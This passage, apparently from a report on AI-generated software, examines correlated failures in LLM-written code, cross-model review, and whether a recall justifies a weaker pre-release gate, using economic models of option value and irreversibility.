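Engineers met the problem of shared mistakes long before AI could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, in the hope that the teams won't make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson found in an experiment that programs from separate teams often failed on the same inputs.

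Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the test with twelve language models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. They counted the tests that two programs both failed and compared this count with the number expected by chance. For example, if each program fails 6 of 30 tests, chance would give 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 shared failures.

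On average, 66% of program pairs had significantly more shared failures on ordinary tests than they would have had if failures were independent, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. A majority vote among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when all three programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

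Most of the twelve models were small or fairly old, and the problems came from programming contests, so the figures may not apply to current agents on large projects. Evidence about stronger models also conflicts. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, while *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlated errors among more accurate models. That older study used multiple-choice questions, which may explain the difference, since two models can easily pick the same wrong option.

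Correlation between programs is only indirect evidence about a gate and a monitor, but some evidence concerns checks themselves. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a study in which tests written by language models mainly covered the kinds of mistakes such models make and left out many human ones. If a model writes both the code and its tests, a misunderstanding in the code may well reappear in the tests.

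Having a different model review the code than the one that wrote it may catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But using both models wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer. The study is small, and Song could not verify some records of the Claude reviews.

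Another model given the same incomplete specification could still miss the upload fault. A complaint from a customer who saw a stranger's tax return doesn't depend on the specification, so it is a useful check even though such complaints are slow and rare.

### Does good recall justify a weaker gate?

Suppose a gate blocks 90% of the expected harm from new artifacts, and a cheaper version blocks 80%. If a recall then prevents 59% of the harm that gets past the gate, the cheaper gate with the recall leaves about 8% of the expected harm, compared with 10% for the stronger gate alone. The stronger gate with the same recall leaves about 4%, so the choice depends on whether the time and money saved by the cheaper gate are worth the additional 4% of expected harm.

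Delay can do harm, because a month of extra testing may leave patients without a useful device, and those who die in that month can't benefit from it later. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that a policy's losses can be irreversible, as can its benefits.

Some faults appear only in use, so more testing may not reveal them. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this for AI as a whole, but the reasoning also applies to a single artifact. Suppose an artifact provides a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also causes a harm of 4 in each. Full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful.

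Releasing the artifact loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But there is a 70% chance that the artifact turns out to be harmless and provides another benefit of 1 in the second period. If a future benefit counts for 90% of a present one, this chance is worth 0.63, so the release gains 0.43 on average over both periods. If users can't stop using the artifact, however, they are also exposed to any harm in the second period, and the release loses 0.38 on average.

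*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) also finds reasons for leniency. In its model, a company tests a product before release and a regulator keeps learning about it afterwards. Strict approval can discourage the company from testing at all, which is a serious loss if the product would greatly benefit other people. The regulator should approve such products on weaker evidence than would be ideal if it also controlled the testing.

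But the regulator in this model can end the harm by withdrawing the product. Once people have copied a file, a regulator can at most stop new downloads. The argument is therefore much stronger for an AI model that runs on its developer's own servers than for a software library with 50,000 copies.

The main argument against a weaker gate comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop land when development is irreversible. If people will learn more about the land's value, leaving it alone for now has an extra benefit, because they can still choose either option later.

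This benefit is known as option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures it as the expected value of choosing the best option after learning the truth, minus the value of the option that looks best on average now. It can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on people disliking risk.

Suppose an AI system designs a coating for water pipes that would earn €10 million in its first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that it is safe and provides another €100 million of benefit, and a 20% chance that it is toxic and does €300 million of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 10 + 80 − 60 = €30 million.

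If the company waits a year and learns nothing, it loses the first €10 million and the expected value is €20 million. If a year of testing reveals whether the coating is toxic, the company can release it only if it is safe, and the expected value is €80 million. The option value is the difference, €60 million. The table shows how a recall changes the comparison.

| Decision | Without a recall | With a recall that prevents 59% of the harm |
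|---|---|---|
| Release now | €30 million | €66 million |
| Wait, and testing reveals the truth | €80 million | €80 million |
| Wait, and testing reveals nothing | €20 million | €56 million |

If testing works, the company should wait unless a recall would prevent more than 83% of the harm, and none of the recalls in the first table of this section does. If testing reveals nothing, waiting only costs the company its first-year earnings.

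Economists who model AI adoption disagree about how fast it should happen, for much the same reason. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about dangers as time passes, however widely they use the technology. They find that society should adopt it gradually, and that companies will adopt it too fast if they don't bear all the damage. Gans assumes that people learn from use, which favours faster adoption as long as they can reverse it.

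Both assumptions can be right for different faults in the same artifact. Anyone can test the upload library for a missing ownership check before release, but how it behaves alongside thousands of other programs may become clear only in use.

Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest keeping a new technology out of the most sensitive sectors until the risk has fallen. A maker could do this by releasing shelf-upload to internal tools before applications like TaxDesk. But the leak would never show up in internal tools, so the maker would learn little about the fault that matters most for TaxDesk.

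A weaker gate can also reduce companies' own efforts to find faults. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can spend resources either on developing a product or on investigating its harms. If the regulator allows products whose harms are unknown and fines companies for known ones, the company has no reason to investigate, because all it could find is a harm that leads to a fine. The paper focuses on products that are hard to modify once someone finds the harm, so its argument fits a pipe coating better than a software library that its maker can patch.

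People may also take more risks if they expect others to fix their mistakes. The economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety rules made drivers less careful, so that more deaths among people outside cars offset the lives saved inside them. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* disputes both the theory and the result. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour, but the direct benefit of the safety devices appeared to be much larger. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman says that critics accept the basic idea and that the debate is about the size of the effect.

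The car studies don't show how large the effect would be for software, but it would have to be large to cancel out a good recall. If a recall prevents 59% of the harm, developers would have to let through about 2.5 times as much harm as before for the total to stay the same. If it prevents 28%, they would have to let through about 39% more.

A maker could reasonably relax pre-release checks for faults that a small rollout reveals quickly and an update fully repairs, such as a crash when someone opens a menu. The case for relaxing them is much weaker for the upload library, because its fault is easy to test for before release and its leaks cannot be undone.
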